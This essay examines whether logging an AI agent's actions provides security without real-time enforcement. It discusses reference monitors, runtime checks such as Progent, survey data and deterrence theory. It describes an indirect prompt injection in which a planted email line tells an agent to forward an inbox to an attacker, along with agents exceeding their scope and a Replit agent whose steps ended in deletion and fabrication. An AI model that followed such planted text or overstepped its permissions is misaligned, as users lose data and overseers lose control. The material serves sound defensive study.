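# Whether logging an AI agent's actions provides security without real-time enforcement

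## Logging, alerting and enforcement in an agent's run

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses a series of actions and other software carries them out. Companies use agents to answer customers, change files, run code and move money. Many also log what their agents do, and some add alerts that notify a person when a logged action looks wrong. Logging an action does not stop it, and security specialists disagree about whether logs make an organisation more secure or only record its failures afterwards. They disagree partly about facts, such as how fast agents act and how much of the damage people can undo, and partly because they use the word "security" to mean different things.

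### How an agent works

The language model in an agent produces only text, so it cannot open a database or send a message itself. The developer therefore gives it, along with the user's instruction, a list of tools, which are named functions with descriptions of what they do and what inputs they need. When the model's output contains a request to use a tool (a tool call), the surrounding software reads the request, runs the function and adds the result to the text the model receives next. This loop repeats until the model's output contains no tool call or the software reaches a limit on steps or cost. One pass from instruction to end is a run, and the sequence of steps in it is the run's trajectory.

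An agent at a company that sells subscriptions might have one tool that searches customer records and another that sends email with attachments. An employee asks it to email a reminder to the forty customers whose subscriptions lapse this month and to attach each customer's last invoice. The model proposes a search. The software runs it, saves the results as a file and returns forty records, including payment histories. The model then proposes the emails one at a time, and the software sends one every ten seconds. The first twelve are correct, but the agent attaches the search file instead of the invoice to the remaining twenty-eight. Each of those twenty-eight customers receives the payment histories of the other thirty-nine.

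Each of those emails was first a proposal, a piece of text that had not yet had any effect. The system's developers decide whether the software does anything between the proposal and the sending. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) treats an agent's autonomy as a design decision that developers can consider separately from the agent's capability. But if the agent can run code, it can write one script that sends all forty emails, and the surrounding software then has one proposal to examine instead of forty.

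### Where each control acts

A pre-action check allows, blocks or holds an action before it takes effect. In the example, a rule against attachments that contain more than one customer's data would block the thirteenth email and allow the first twelve. A rule that holds every attachment for an employee's approval would also work if the employee opened the file. Ordinary access permissions are a coarse check of the same type, but they would not help here because the agent needs both of its tools. Some people argue that security requires a check before each action.

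After the thirteenth email has gone out, the software writes a log entry, which might include the time, the tool, the inputs and the result. This record is a post-hoc log if people or programs read it only after the actions have taken effect. If a program read the same entries second by second, a control could use them to act during the run.

An alert is a notice to a person or program that a recorded action looks wrong. It does not stop anything by itself. Some alerts come from fixed rules, and others come from anomaly detection, which flags behaviour that departs from an expected pattern, whether or not it breaks a rule. The thirteenth email might trigger an alert because its attachment is many times larger than the previous twelve. A legitimate email sending a customer a long invoice might trigger one for the same reason.

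How much an alert helps the customers further down the list depends on the detection delay, which is the time from an action to the alert about it, and the response delay, which is the time from the alert until the agent is stopped or restricted. At one email every ten seconds, the run ends four and a half minutes after the first faulty message. If the alert takes four minutes, twenty-five faulty emails will have gone out by the time it arrives, and if an analyst needs another minute to read it, the run will end before they finish.

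A pausing monitor is a program that watches a run and can suspend it without waiting for the analyst, though some actions may already have taken effect. If the monitor suspends the run as soon as it has seen three oversized attachments, three of the 28 customers receive the file. Pre-action checks and pausing monitors together make up real-time enforcement, which covers any mechanism that can stop an agent during its run.

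A monitor can also consider an agent's sequence of actions, whereas a simple permission applies to one operation at a time. Tech Policy Press' *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* describes how developers define what an agent may do command by command, while the consequences build up over many commands. Its example is an agent from Replit, a coding platform, whose steps each looked plausible but together ended in deletion and fabrication. The subscription agent has the same weakness on a smaller scale. The company allows it to search records, attach files and write to customers, and the fault becomes visible only when someone connects the attached file with the search that produced it several steps earlier. A pre-action check can also make that connection if its designers supply it with the earlier steps, but a plain list of permitted operations cannot.

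Software can also respond to an alert with an automatic policy change, which changes an agent's permissions without prior human approval. For instance, the company's software might withdraw the agent's right to attach files. This amounts to real-time enforcement if it takes effect while the agent is still working through the list, but a change that takes effect an hour later protects only next month's customers.

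All of these responses depend on the quality of the judgement that triggers them, which can be measured by its false alarm rate and its precision. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless runs that the system flags, and precision is the share of alerts that concern a real problem. A system can have a low false alarm rate and still have low precision. Suppose that the company makes 1,000 runs, of which ten go wrong, and that its detector flags eight of the ten along with twenty of the 990 harmless ones. The false alarm rate is about 2%, but precision is only 29%, because eight of the 28 alerts concern a real problem.

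### Five meanings of security

People who argue about whether logs provide security may have any of five aims in mind:

- Preventing harm: no customer receives the file.
- Limiting harm: three customers receive it instead of twenty-eight.
- Recovering from harm: the company works out who received what, asks those people to delete it, informs the customers whose data leaked and repairs what it can. A backup can bring back a deleted record, but nothing makes a leaked payment history private again.
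- Assigning responsibility: the company, a court or an insurer establishes whether the fault lay with the employee's instruction, the model, the developer who had the search tool save everything in one file, or an outsider who tampered with a record.
- Deterring repetition: the same failure becomes less likely next time, because people who expect scrutiny take more care, or because the company has changed the agent. Deterrence in the ordinary sense works on the people involved. A model that starts each run with no memory of the last one has no past penalty to take into account.

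People who deny that logging is security usually mean the first of these, and in that sense they are right by definition, because a record read afterwards cannot prevent the action it describes. People who call logging an ordinary part of security usually mean the last three. That claim is also hard to dispute, because without a record the company could not tell which twenty-eight customers to write to. To that extent, the two sides are using the word "security" differently and do not contradict each other.

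Much of the remaining disagreement concerns limiting harm. An alert that triggers no automatic action may or may not reach a person in time. People also disagree about how much recovery and responsibility are worth when nobody can undo the harm. Even prevention is less clear-cut than the definition suggests when the company runs the same agent every month. The company can use the log of January's failure to prevent one in February, but only after letting January's happen. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm January's failure did.

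Suppose an agent has fixed permissions. Within those permissions, no check can block an action before it happens and no monitor can pause the agent, but software logs every action and may raise alerts from the log. How much of each of the five aims can the organisation still achieve?

Without real-time enforcement, logging prevents no harm during the run. The organisation can limit only harm that continues to grow after the run ends. If the leaked file contained card numbers, for example, the organisation could have them cancelled before a thief used them. How well logging serves the other three aims depends on the quality of the record and what people do after reading it.

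### What organisations do now

The most direct evidence about current practice comes from an online survey of 418 IT and security professionals, conducted in January 2026 by the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry body for cloud-computing security. Some of the answers concern scope violations, the Alliance's term for cases where an agent goes beyond the task, authority or access it was supposed to have. Cloud Security Alliance guidance gives the example of a procurement agent that should only suggest vendors but emails a supplier to request a quote. Such an agent may not have broken through any technical barrier, since it may have used an email tool it already had.

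When an agent exceeds its scope, 38% of respondents said that the action requires human approval, 24% "require it be logged" and 11% block it automatically. The Alliance's release does not include the wording of the question or specify whether the 24% only log the action. Respondents seem more likely to have chosen one answer each than several, because an organisation that blocks an action would normally log it too, which would make 24% a strangely low figure if multiple answers were allowed. If so, roughly a quarter of respondents log an out-of-scope action and let it proceed. The three figures add up to 73%, and the release does not account for the rest.

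On the same reading, 49% hold or block such actions, so real-time enforcement is more common than logging alone, at least as a stated policy. But the policy can be applied only if a person or system recognises an action as out of scope before it happens. The subscription agent's thirteenth email went to a customer on the list with a file attached, as the employee had asked. An organisation could therefore sincerely report that it requires human approval for out-of-scope actions, and its agent could still send all twenty-eight emails.

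Most respondents to a Cloud Security Alliance survey do not monitor their agents continuously. In the survey report, *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026), 59% describe their monitoring as largely periodic. Only 16% have continuous real-time monitoring, according to Simko (2026) in *Autonomous, But Not Controlled*, a blog post from Token Security, which commissioned the survey. Simko writes that all the others rely on checks at single points in time, but the 59% and 16% leave a quarter of respondents unaccounted for. The report's recommendations include a move towards continuous or event-driven detection, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Unchecked AI Agents Cause Cybersecurity Incidents at Two Thirds of Firms*. That would shorten the detection delay, but stopping the agent would still require a further mechanism.

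Most respondents still keep people involved in at least some of their agents' work. Just over half (53%) let agents act alone on low-risk tasks and have people review riskier ones, 24% keep a person involved in most tasks, and 13% run fully autonomous agents. Cloud Security Alliance's *The Shadow AI Agent Problem in Enterprise Environments* (2026) describes many organisations as setting limits and intervening when the risk rises, rather than trying to stop every action in real time.

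A second survey, by the research firm Enterprise Management Associates, suggests that intervention can be slow. It questioned 202 decision-makers at organisations with at least 1,000 employees, TechInformed reported. Only 32% could detect and contain an out-of-scope action within minutes by automated means, and 55% needed hours and manual steps, according to SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise*. The subscription agent would have finished its list long before then. SecurityBrief UK adds that 34% check an agent's authorisation when it attempts a specific action. Most respondents rely instead on periodic reviews, or on permissions granted at the start and left in place.

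Failures are common in these surveys, though definitions differ. In the Cloud Security Alliance's January survey, 65% of respondents reported at least one incident involving an agent in the past year, most often resulting in data exposure. In a separate Alliance survey, 53% of organisations reported scope violations. In the Enterprise Management Associates survey, 65% had seen an agent act outside its scope, made up of 29% who suffered measurable damage and 36% who caught the problem before it did material harm. More than half of the organisations with a known violation therefore reported catching it in time, which is some evidence that people or software can intervene before material harm occurs, but the figures do not show which of the two intervened, or how.

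Token Security, Zenity and Cequence Security, which sell security products for agents, sponsored the three surveys. Token Security also helped write the questionnaire for the January survey. The percentages are self-reported, so they are better evidence of what security staff believe about their controls than of how those controls perform.

The January survey gives a reason to doubt those beliefs. Although 68% of respondents were highly confident in their view of the agents in their organisation, 82% had discovered at least one previously unknown agent in the past year. The Alliance concludes that safeguards may not take effect at all for an agent that nobody has registered. Such an agent may also go unlogged. If an employee had built the subscription agent without telling the security team, the team would have had no rule to block the thirteenth email, and quite possibly no log of it.

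## The view that security requires a check before each action

By the time the subscription company's software logs the thirteenth email, the customer already has the file. Some security specialists conclude that an organisation has security only if something checks each action after the model proposes it and before it takes effect.

An article from ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security managers, says of the AI systems that most companies run: "They can log what happened. They cannot interrupt what is about to happen." Its author had previously argued that companies need audit trails that can prove how a system arrived at a sensitive answer. The author still wants these records but now argues that they come too late to count as control. In the article's example, an employee asks an internal assistant to summarise a transaction, and the assistant retrieves documents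 that the employee has no clearance to read. A log would help investigators, but the author wants software to decide, before the answer appears, whether to allow it, release a version with sensitive fields masked, or stop and refer the matter to a person.

Developers often put an agent's limits in its system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before the user's request. Ariel Assaraf, the chief executive of Coralogix, says in Help Net Security's *Stop watching what AI agents say and start watching what they do* that a system prompt "can describe a boundary" but "cannot enforce one." He thinks companies have to assume that an agent technically able to cross a boundary might do so at some point. His company puts a check between the agent and its tools and never gives the agent unrestricted credentials. Coralogix sells software for monitoring computer systems, and Assaraf's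 team also builds controls for agents, so he has a commercial interest in both records and enforcement.

The speed of agents also supports this view. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) reports average run times of 25.4 seconds for agents that wrote and ran code and 9.82 seconds for agents that carried out household robot tasks. An analyst alerted at the first step would have less than half a minute to open the alert, understand it and stop the agent. More than half of the respondents to the Enterprise Management Associates survey needed hours. Even an instant response would come after the action that triggered the alert had taken effect.

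### The reference monitor

The idea is much older than AI agents. In 1972 the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and it asked a panel of specialists how to make that safe. The panel's report, Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972), identifies the central unsolved threat as a malicious user who has permission to run programs on the machine and writes one that takes control of the operating system. Commercial systems could not withstand such a user, because their designers had built the controls to contain accidents. Anderson argued that attacking a system and repairing each flaw would not make it safe either, because if the testers failed to get in, the owner would learn only that the state of the system's security was unknown. Every test team the panel knew of had broken in. The panel concluded that designers had to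 build security in from the start, because they had little chance of adding it later.

The design associated with the study is the reference monitor, a component that compares every attempt to open a file or use a device with a set of authorisations. It has to meet three requirements:

- It must run on every access. If a program can reach the file by a second route, the rules on the first route protect nothing.
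- It must be tamper-proof, so that the programs under its control cannot alter it or its rules.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test it thoroughly, since otherwise they have no grounds for believing that it works.

Like a malicious user, an agent has legitimate access, and nobody can be sure how it will use that access, particularly after it has read text that an attacker wrote. The tool call is the obvious place to put a monitor. *Progent* (Shi, He et al., 2025) puts its monitor there because an agent affects the outside world only through tool calls, and because a tool call has a fixed structure that a rule can test.

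Checking every access is harder when one of the agent's tools runs code. *Aegis OS* (2026) proposes an operating-system layer for coding agents and analyses 52 real sessions with them. The sessions contained 11,070 shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), and 39% of those chained several commands together or contained a script. A check that examines only the first command in a chain misses the rest.

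The demand that people be able to verify the monitor is a reason to judge actions with short rules rather than a second language model. An engineer can read a short rule and work out what it will do with any input, but nobody can do this for a model with billions of parameters.

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) extends the principle from file access to every step of an agent's work. Tallam, of the enterprise AI company Kamiwaza, places checks at seven points, from forming a plan to writing the audit record. An action goes ahead only if every relevant control confirms it, so a fault in one control can halt legitimate work. The ISACA article warns that a company adds a new point of failure if it has not decided what should happen when the checks themselves fail.

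### Which policies a monitor can enforce

Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), asked what a monitor could achieve if it could only observe a program's steps and halt the program before a forbidden one. He represented a run as a sequence of steps, σ, and wrote σ[..i] for its first i steps. The monitor has information about the steps so far. It has none about what the program will do next, or what the program would have done with different inputs. Schneider derived three conditions that any policy must meet if such a monitor is to enforce it:

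- The policy must judge each run on its own, without comparing it with other runs.
- A bad beginning must stay bad. If a sequence τ breaks the policy, then so does every longer run that begins with τ. Otherwise the monitor would have to let a violation pass in the hope that later steps would repair it, and the program might end before they did.
- Every violation must show up after a finite number of steps. If σ breaks the policy, there is some i for which σ[..i] already breaks it.

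Computer scientists call policies that meet these conditions safety properties. Each one amounts to a requirement that some specified bad thing never happens.

Schneider's example of an enforceable policy is that a program may not send messages after it has read a file. The monitor starts in a "no file read" state, in which it permits every step. When the program reads a file, the monitor moves to a "file read" state, in which it permits every step except sending. If the program is then about to send a message, the monitor halts it. The violation would occur at one identifiable step, and the monitor can detect it by storing only whether a file has been read.

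By contrast, no such monitor can enforce the policy that a customer who pays will eventually receive the service. However long the seller has gone without delivering, it might still deliver at the next step, so the monitor can never identify a violation, and halting the seller would guarantee one. Once the customer has paid, the monitor can block every action except delivery, but the seller can still fail to act. Similarly, a check that can stop the agent from sending a subscriber the wrong file cannot make it send the right invoice.

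A monitor can tell exactly when a deadline is missed, but it may not be able to enforce the deadline. Schneider considers a rule that nobody may wait more than a set number of seconds for a resource. A monitor can detect a violation but cannot prevent it, because time keeps passing after the program is halted. If the rule counts the program's steps instead of seconds, a monitor can enforce it. Later theorists proved that monitors that can also suppress or insert actions can enforce some policies that monitors limited to halting the program cannot.

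The theory also explains why checks tend to block too much. Whether a message reveals a secret depends partly on what the message would have been if the secret had been different, and no one can determine that from a single run. Designers therefore enforce a stricter policy that rules out the leak along with some harmless behaviour. Schneider notes that this approach, taken to its limit, forbids every run. The ban on sending after reading would have protected the subscription company's customers, but it would also have stopped all forty reminders, because the agent has to search the records before writing to anyone. A more useful rule would check the contents of each attachment against the recipient.

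### A check on a tool call, step by step

In Wang and colleagues' system, each rule has a triggering event, a condition to test and a response. In their introductory example, a user asks an agent to transfer $100 to Bob. The trigger is any proposed transfer, and the condition is that the recipient is not a verified family member. If the condition holds, the software asks the user to confirm before any money moves. Other rules can stop the run, carry out a different action or make the model reconsider its plan.

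Progent, the system Shi and colleagues built, also changes its rules during a run. In their example, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice emailed.

1. A language model drafts a policy from the user's request alone. The policy permits one call, a search for Alice's email with that subject line.
2. The agent runs the search. Alice's list asks for a summary of the user's recent emails, posted to the user's account on Slack, a workplace messaging service. The policy-writing model proposes permission to read emails, look up the account name and post messages. An SMT solver, a program that settles logical questions by calculation, then compares the old policy with the new one. If A(P) is the set of tool calls that a policy P allows, a new policy P′ takes effect automatically only when A(P′) ⊆ A(P). Here the new policy allows more than the old one, so it needs approval.
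3. The agent looks up the account name, "alice". The model proposes to restrict Slack messages to that account. The solver confirms that this only removes permissions, and the change takes effect at once.
4. The agent reads twenty recent emails. An attacker has planted a sentence in one of them that tells the agent to forward the inbox to an outside address. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection.
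5. The agent proposes the email to the attacker. The software looks for a rule that permits it, finds none and refuses, because it blocks every call that no rule allows. It returns an error message to the agent, which carries on and posts the summary to Slack.

The planted sentence might also have led the policy-writing model to propose permission to send email. The solver would have classified this as an expansion of the agent's permissions, which would have needed approval.

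Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, travel, messaging and office tasks with planted instructions. Attacks succeeded in 39.9% of cases without Progent and 1.0% with it, and the agent completed about as many legitimate tasks with Progent as without it. On a second benchmark, ASB, the attack success rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the remaining successful attacks used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools.

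Wang and colleagues report that their rules caught over 90% of unsafe executions by code-running agents. They gave an agent 750 risky instructions, and it tried to run code in 422 cases. The rules flagged 333 of those, or 79%. The figure rises to 91% without two categories in which the agent's code turned out not to contain the intended flaw. The rules referred flagged code to a person instead of blocking it automatically. The researchers reviewed the code themselves, judged about one in six of the flagged programs harmless, and let them run. They had also written the rules from detailed descriptions of the risks in the dataset, so the result is better evidence that rules can stop known dangers than that they will stop new ones.

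### How long a check takes

Rule-based checks can run before every action without slowing the agent badly. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds for Aegis, a program that intercepts tool calls before they run. The delay, measured over 1,000 consecutive interceptions, includes extracting the text from the call, sending it over a network connection and back, scanning it for signs of risk and applying the company's policies. In 99% of cases it was at most 23.1 milliseconds, whereas the model typically takes between one and thirty seconds to produce its next output. These figures exclude the time a person takes to decide a case that Aegis refers for review.

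*AgentSpec* reports even shorter times: 1.42 milliseconds to load a rule and 2.83 milliseconds to test its conditions on a code-running agent. Both figures cover less of the process than the Aegis figure, so they do not show that Aegis is the slower design.

The delay a check adds depends mainly on how difficult the judgement is. *Governed MCP* (2026) describes a six-layer check in which the language model takes about 358 milliseconds, roughly 30,000 times as long as the other layers combined (about 11.3 microseconds). The fast text filter alone caught about 13 of 50 hostile prompts in one test, so much of the detection depends on the language model. But even 358 milliseconds is short compared with the time an agent's own model takes to choose an action. The more serious objections concern the rules and the people who have to approve exceptions.

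### Cases that nobody foresaw

A rule protects only against what its author thought of. Wang and colleagues asked a language model to write rules for the code-running agent, and these rules caught 87.26% of the risky code. Some rules failed because they recognised only the sensitive files in the examples, so the agent could delete a similar file that nobody had listed. Handwritten rules have gaps too. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises Progent because its guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, and people make mistakes when they write them.

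Supporters of pre-action checks can reply that the software should refuse any action that no rule permits, which would also block actions nobody foresaw. Progent blocked the email to the attacker this way. Its rules allowed the agent to search and read email, but no rule allowed it to send email.

Refusing by default works less well when the agent misuses something it needs. The subscription agent had to send emails with attachments, and a policy that allowed one attachment per customer on the list would have let all forty go out. To prevent this, someone had to think of checking the file's contents. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that Progent cannot stop attacks that stay within the permissions a task requires, such as text that persuades an agent to choose the attacker's product from several valid options. Rules that judge one call at a time also miss harmful sequences of harmless-looking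 steps, although a rule that takes earlier calls into account, like Schneider's, can catch the sequences its author anticipated.

Another reply is to add a check that does not depend on a complete list. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes Agent-Sentry, which applies fixed rules and also compares an agent's actions with patterns from past legitimate runs. It stopped 94.3% of otherwise successful injections on two benchmarks and let 95.1% of harmless runs through. The added check covers more cases, but about one harmless run in twenty does not finish, and the system's decisions no longer rest only on rules that people can verify.

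### Harmless actions that rules block

In Wang and colleagues' robot tests, the rules stopped all dangerous behaviour in ten categories, such as pouring water onto a laptop. The share of safe tasks that the agent completed fell from 58.62% to 54.26%, a relative drop of about 7%, which the researchers consider perhaps acceptable. Rules written by a language model could be much cruder. Given a vague instruction to prevent unsafe pouring, the model banned all pouring, including watering houseplants.

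Small error rates also add up over a long session. Aegis wrongly flagged six of 500 harmless calls (1.2%). The coding sessions in *Aegis OS*, which describes a different system, averaged 540 tool calls. If the same error rate held there, an average session would include six or seven mistaken interventions.

Better rules can recover some of this work. Shi and colleagues compared Progent with other defences, including one that removes any tool the task does not seem to need. That defence blocked fewer attacks than Progent and let the agent complete fewer tasks, because it could not distinguish a message to Alice from a message to an attacker. Progent checks the recipient as well as the tool. Its error message also lets the agent try another way to finish the task, so a mistaken refusal does not have to end the run.

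Supporters can also argue that wrongly blocking an action does less harm than wrongly allowing one. If a check wrongly holds a reminder, the company can send it an hour later, but it cannot take back a payment history once it has been released. This argument is persuasive for the subscription agent but less so for an agent that repairs a failing system, where a mistaken refusal prolongs the failure. Assaraf said in the Help Net Security interview that requiring approval for every action on a live system made agents "nearly useless during incidents". He would let an agent read within an approved scope without asking, check reversible changes more closely and require a person's approval for irreversible or far-reaching ones. This is a considerable concession, since a company that follows his advice still checks every action but no longer has a person review most of them.

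### People who stop reading

When a system's rules don't settle whether to allow an action, the system usually asks a person. The 52 coding sessions in *Aegis OS* contained 28,087 tool calls, including 11,070 shell commands and 3,836 file edits. If developers had to approve only the commands and edits, they would get about 287 requests per session, which would take about 48 minutes at ten seconds each. People would plausibly start to click "yes" without reading, a problem that *Aegis OS* calls authorization fatigue, but this is an inference because the paper counts tool calls and does not measure attention.

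A careless approver weakens some designs more than others. In Wang and colleagues' tests of code-running agents, the rules only referred code to a person, so someone who approved everything would have let all 333 flagged programs run. For their main results, Shi and colleagues had software approve every expansion of the policy, to imitate a user with little awareness of security. Attacks on AgentDojo still succeeded only 1.0% of the time, compared with none when a person reviewed the initial policy and every expansion. With automatic approval, however, Progent's formal guarantee no longer applies, and protection depends on the policy-writing model not proposing the permission the attacker wants.

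The usual response to approval fatigue is to ask for approval less often. In Progent's tests, only 6% of policy updates expanded the agent's permissions and so needed approval. *Aegis OS* reports 15 approvals of escalated actions in 2,040 tool calls, over five working sessions in which the developers used their own system. That averages three requests per session, which a person can plausibly read with care.

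Reducing the number of approval requests helps only if the remaining requests cover the right actions, and someone has to choose those actions in advance. The subscription company could ask its employee to approve the whole mailing once instead of forty times. But if the software showed the first email as a sample, the employee would open a correct invoice, approve the mailing and send out twenty-eight copies of the wrong file.

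## The view that records made afterwards also provide security

The subscription company's check achieved nothing, because the employee approved the mailing after opening one correct invoice. The company still has its log, though, and some specialists argue that a log can provide security by itself, because most security outside computing depends on the chance that somebody will find out afterwards who did what.

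### Locks and punishment

Houses are easy to break into, and in many places people do not even lock their doors. Butler Lampson argues in *Computer Security in the Real World*, an essay he wrote at Microsoft, that people live with such weak protection because burglars weigh the value of the goods against the risk of punishment. He defines that risk as the severity of the punishment times the probability of receiving it. Locks keep out casual intruders, but they do not have to stop determined ones if the police catch enough burglars to make burglary not worth the risk.

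Much stronger protection exists, but people rarely want it. Safe deposit boxes can resist determined thieves, but bank customers use them only for things they seldom need, because the boxes are expensive and inconvenient. Lampson thinks computer owners choose in the same way. He also points out that organisations soon learn when an employee has too little access, because the employee cannot work and complains, but they don't notice too much access until an audit or an obvious attack. The same is probably true of agents. A developer whose agent's actions keep being refused will widen its permissions, and an audit of the log is one of the few occasions when anyone would think of narrowing them again.

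Lampson later took a stronger position. In *Retroactive Security* (2013), he calls access control a failure and proposes concentrating on breaches after they happen, by punishing offenders and undoing damage. Microsoft's *Retroactive security (slides)*, from the same talk, contrasts the things that happened with the many more that might. According to Bristol Cryptography Blog's *Retroactive Security* (2012), an audience of security researchers heard an earlier version of the talk "with a fair degree of astonishment".

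Lampson still wanted access control, but he wanted it to be coarser so that it would be more reliable and less intrusive, with authentication and auditing as the most important features. An agent with broad fixed permissions and a log of everything it does comes close to this.

Udell (2002), in *ACLs don't scale, accountability does*, reports a related argument by Dan Geer, then chief technology officer of the security firm @stake. Geer argued that surveillance and accountability scale, but access control lists (ACLs), which set out who may do what with a resource, do not. A full table of permissions for 5,000 users and 10,000 files has fifty million entries, and nobody can understand or maintain it. Progent weakens this argument for agents because a language model drafts a narrow policy for each task and no administrator has to maintain the table, though someone still has to judge whether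 the draft is right.

### Optimistic security

In *Enforcing Well-formed and Partially-formed Transactions for Unix*, Povey (1999) argues that security systems consider the risk of granting access but ignore the risk of refusing it. In Povey's example, a user with an urgent deadline finds that someone has changed the printer's settings. The administrator is away, and the user is not allowed to edit the settings file.

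He divides actions into three categories. The rules explicitly allow legitimate actions and explicitly forbid dangerous ones. Questionable actions, such as editing the printer settings, fall in between. They need privileges the user does not normally have, but they may be justified. Most systems refuse them. An optimistic system permits and records them, and the administrator decides later whether to accept the action, reverse it or discipline the user.

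Povey states that optimistic security depends on users generally behaving well, seldom needing to take questionable actions, and the administrator being able to repair the damage. To make repair possible, his design requires every questionable operation to come with a second operation that reverses or compensates for it. The software writes both to an append-only log, and an operation without a certified reversal does not run. Optimistic security therefore still includes a check before the action, which tests whether someone could undo it and leaves until later whether the user should have taken it.

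Such a scheme could work for an agent that reorganised the subscription company's files, but not for the mailing, because a sent email cannot be retrieved. Povey recommended strict controls for accounting and financial systems, where he thought the risk of fraud outweighed the benefit of optimistic controls. He saw more use for optimistic controls in urgent, collaborative work such as health care. The other two assumptions are also weaker for agents than for office staff. An agent that makes hundreds of tool calls in a session may take questionable actions far more often than a person would, and the administrator would have to review them all.

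Strict rules can also make the record worse. According to a paper on file sharing that Bruce Schneier discusses in *Laissez-Faire Access Control*, people who cannot share files through the official system will find another way, and the alternatives rarely leave as good an audit trail.

### Judgements that cannot come first

Weitzner, Abelson and colleagues (2007), in *Information Accountability*, argue that debates about privacy and copyright have focused too much on restricting access. They prefer systems that let people see how others have used information and hold them to account for misuse. Several of the same researchers later gave examples of decisions that are impossible or expensive to make beforehand. Under US copyright law, for instance, whether someone may copy a passage depends partly on what the passage is and what they want it for, so they need to read the document first. Feigenbaum,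 Hendler and colleagues, in *Accountability and Deterrence in Online Life*, add that banks often don't verify the signatures on small cheques unless a customer disputes one.

Feigenbaum and colleagues' medical example is closer to the problem with agents. A doctor treating another practice's patient in an emergency does not normally have a right to see the patient's records. Under their scheme, the doctor presents an identity card and a short explanation, receives temporary access, and leaves an entry in a log that auditors examine periodically. A company could give the same kind of emergency access to an agent that repairs failing systems. However, the scheme protects patients because a doctor who abuses it risks their career, and that deterrent does not apply to an agent.

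### The deterrence calculation

Suppose someone can gain $1,000 by breaking a rule, investigators catch 5% of the people who do so, and each person caught pays $50,000. The expected penalty is 0.05 × $50,000 = $2,500, so breaking the rule loses $1,500 on average, even though 95% of offenders are not caught. A person who cares only about the average outcome will follow the rule when pF > g, where g is the gain, p the probability of paying the penalty and F its size. With this gain and penalty, deterrence works as long as p is above 2%.

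This is why supporters can say that an incomplete and rarely read log still protects people. But p is the product of four probabilities: that the log contains the action, that someone notices it, that investigators trace it to the right person, and that somebody with authority imposes the penalty. If these are 90%, 20%, 50% and 50%, p is 4.5% and the expected penalty is $2,250. If investigators can trace only 10% of cases, p falls to 0.9% and the expected penalty to $450, which is less than the gain, so the log no longer deters anyone even though it is as complete as before.

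The offender also has to be able to pay the penalty. Someone who owns only $10,000 can lose no more than that in a fine, so a 5% chance of losing it is an expected loss of $500.

Feigenbaum and colleagues define the terms more exactly. Someone is accountable under a policy if, whenever they violate it, there is some positive probability that they are or could be punished. Punishment means that the violation leaves them worse off than they would have been without it. A fine of $800 for an offence worth $1,000 would not count as punishment, since the offender keeps $200. But "some positive probability" is a weak requirement. A one-in-a-thousand chance of the $50,000 penalty makes a person accountable by this definition, even though the expected cost is only $50.

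Nobody intended the leak in the subscription company's case or gained anything from it. The calculation can still apply if the gain is the money saved by skipping a precaution. Suppose that testing the mailing properly would have cost $1,000 and removed the risk, that an untested mailing has a one-in-ten chance of leaking data, and that a regulator learns of half of all leaks and fines the company $50,000 for each. The chance of a fine is again 5%, so the expected fine is $2,500, and a company that works this out will pay for the test.

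### Whom the penalty reaches

Penalizing the agent itself does not deter it, because it may start its next run with no memory of the penalty. Retraining can change how a model behaves, but the change comes from the developer repairing the model, not from the threat of retraining.

The operator is a better candidate for deterrence. Operators include the employee who gives the instruction, who can lose money or a job, and the company that sets the permissions, which can lose money. The prospect of a penalty affects how they set up the agent, how much they test it and which tasks they give it. But it does not affect any of the several hundred actions that the agent then takes, most of which no person considers individually.

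The operator often controls the log as well. The political scientist Richard Mulgan, whom Feigenbaum and colleagues cite, defines the core of accountability as giving an account to an outside party with the authority to demand one. A company can hold its employees accountable in this sense, but reading its own logs does not make the company accountable to anyone. If it expects a fine for every leak that comes to light, it has a reason to limit what it records and reads, unless a law, a customer or an insurer requires otherwise.

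Penalties could also fall on a vendor, such as the model's developer or the supplier of the search tool that saved forty customers' records in one file. The vendor may be the party that could have prevented the failure most cheaply. For the vendor to be penalized, investigators have to follow the chain that Nian and colleagues describe, from user to agent to skill (an add-on that gives the agent instructions for a type of task) to tool to outside service. In one of their examples, an agent passes a task to a second agent, which uses a third party's skill to call an outside service, and the log records only the second agent's call. Their interceptor, Aegis, reliably identifies the program that made a call but only part of the chain behind it. Contracts and courts would then have to divide the blame using incomplete evidence, and each party could blame the next one in the chain.

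An outsider who plants an instruction in an email can be anonymous and in another country, so p is close to zero and a larger penalty hardly helps. Lampson wrote that in national security it is more important not to make mistakes, because no police or courts can punish the attackers. The same reasoning favours checks in advance for any agent that reads text from strangers. Deterrence is most plausible against carelessness and misuse by identifiable employees and companies. When an unknown attacker misleads an agent whose operator took reasonable care, the threat of punishment may deter nobody.

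### Failures that no rule foresaw

Even if nobody fears a penalty, logs are useful because they also record actions that nobody had thought to forbid. In *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) reply to people who would constrain agents instead of monitoring them that "constraints alone assume you can predict failures." They want monitoring that can intervene in real time, but their argument also applies to logs, although people discover the failures later.

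At the subscription company, the discovery might begin with a customer's complaint. An analyst opens the log, sees that twenty-eight emails carried the same attachment, and traces the file back to the search that produced it. The company can then write the rule it lacked, which compares the account numbers in each attachment with the recipient's. It can also test the rule on last year's mailings to see how many harmless emails it would have blocked, which it could otherwise learn only by blocking real reminders.

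Feigenbaum and colleagues propose much the same process for fields that have no agreed rules yet. An organisation can track how people use sensitive information, work out good practice from those cases, and revise it as more cases arise. Companies arguably have no agreed rules for AI agents yet either.

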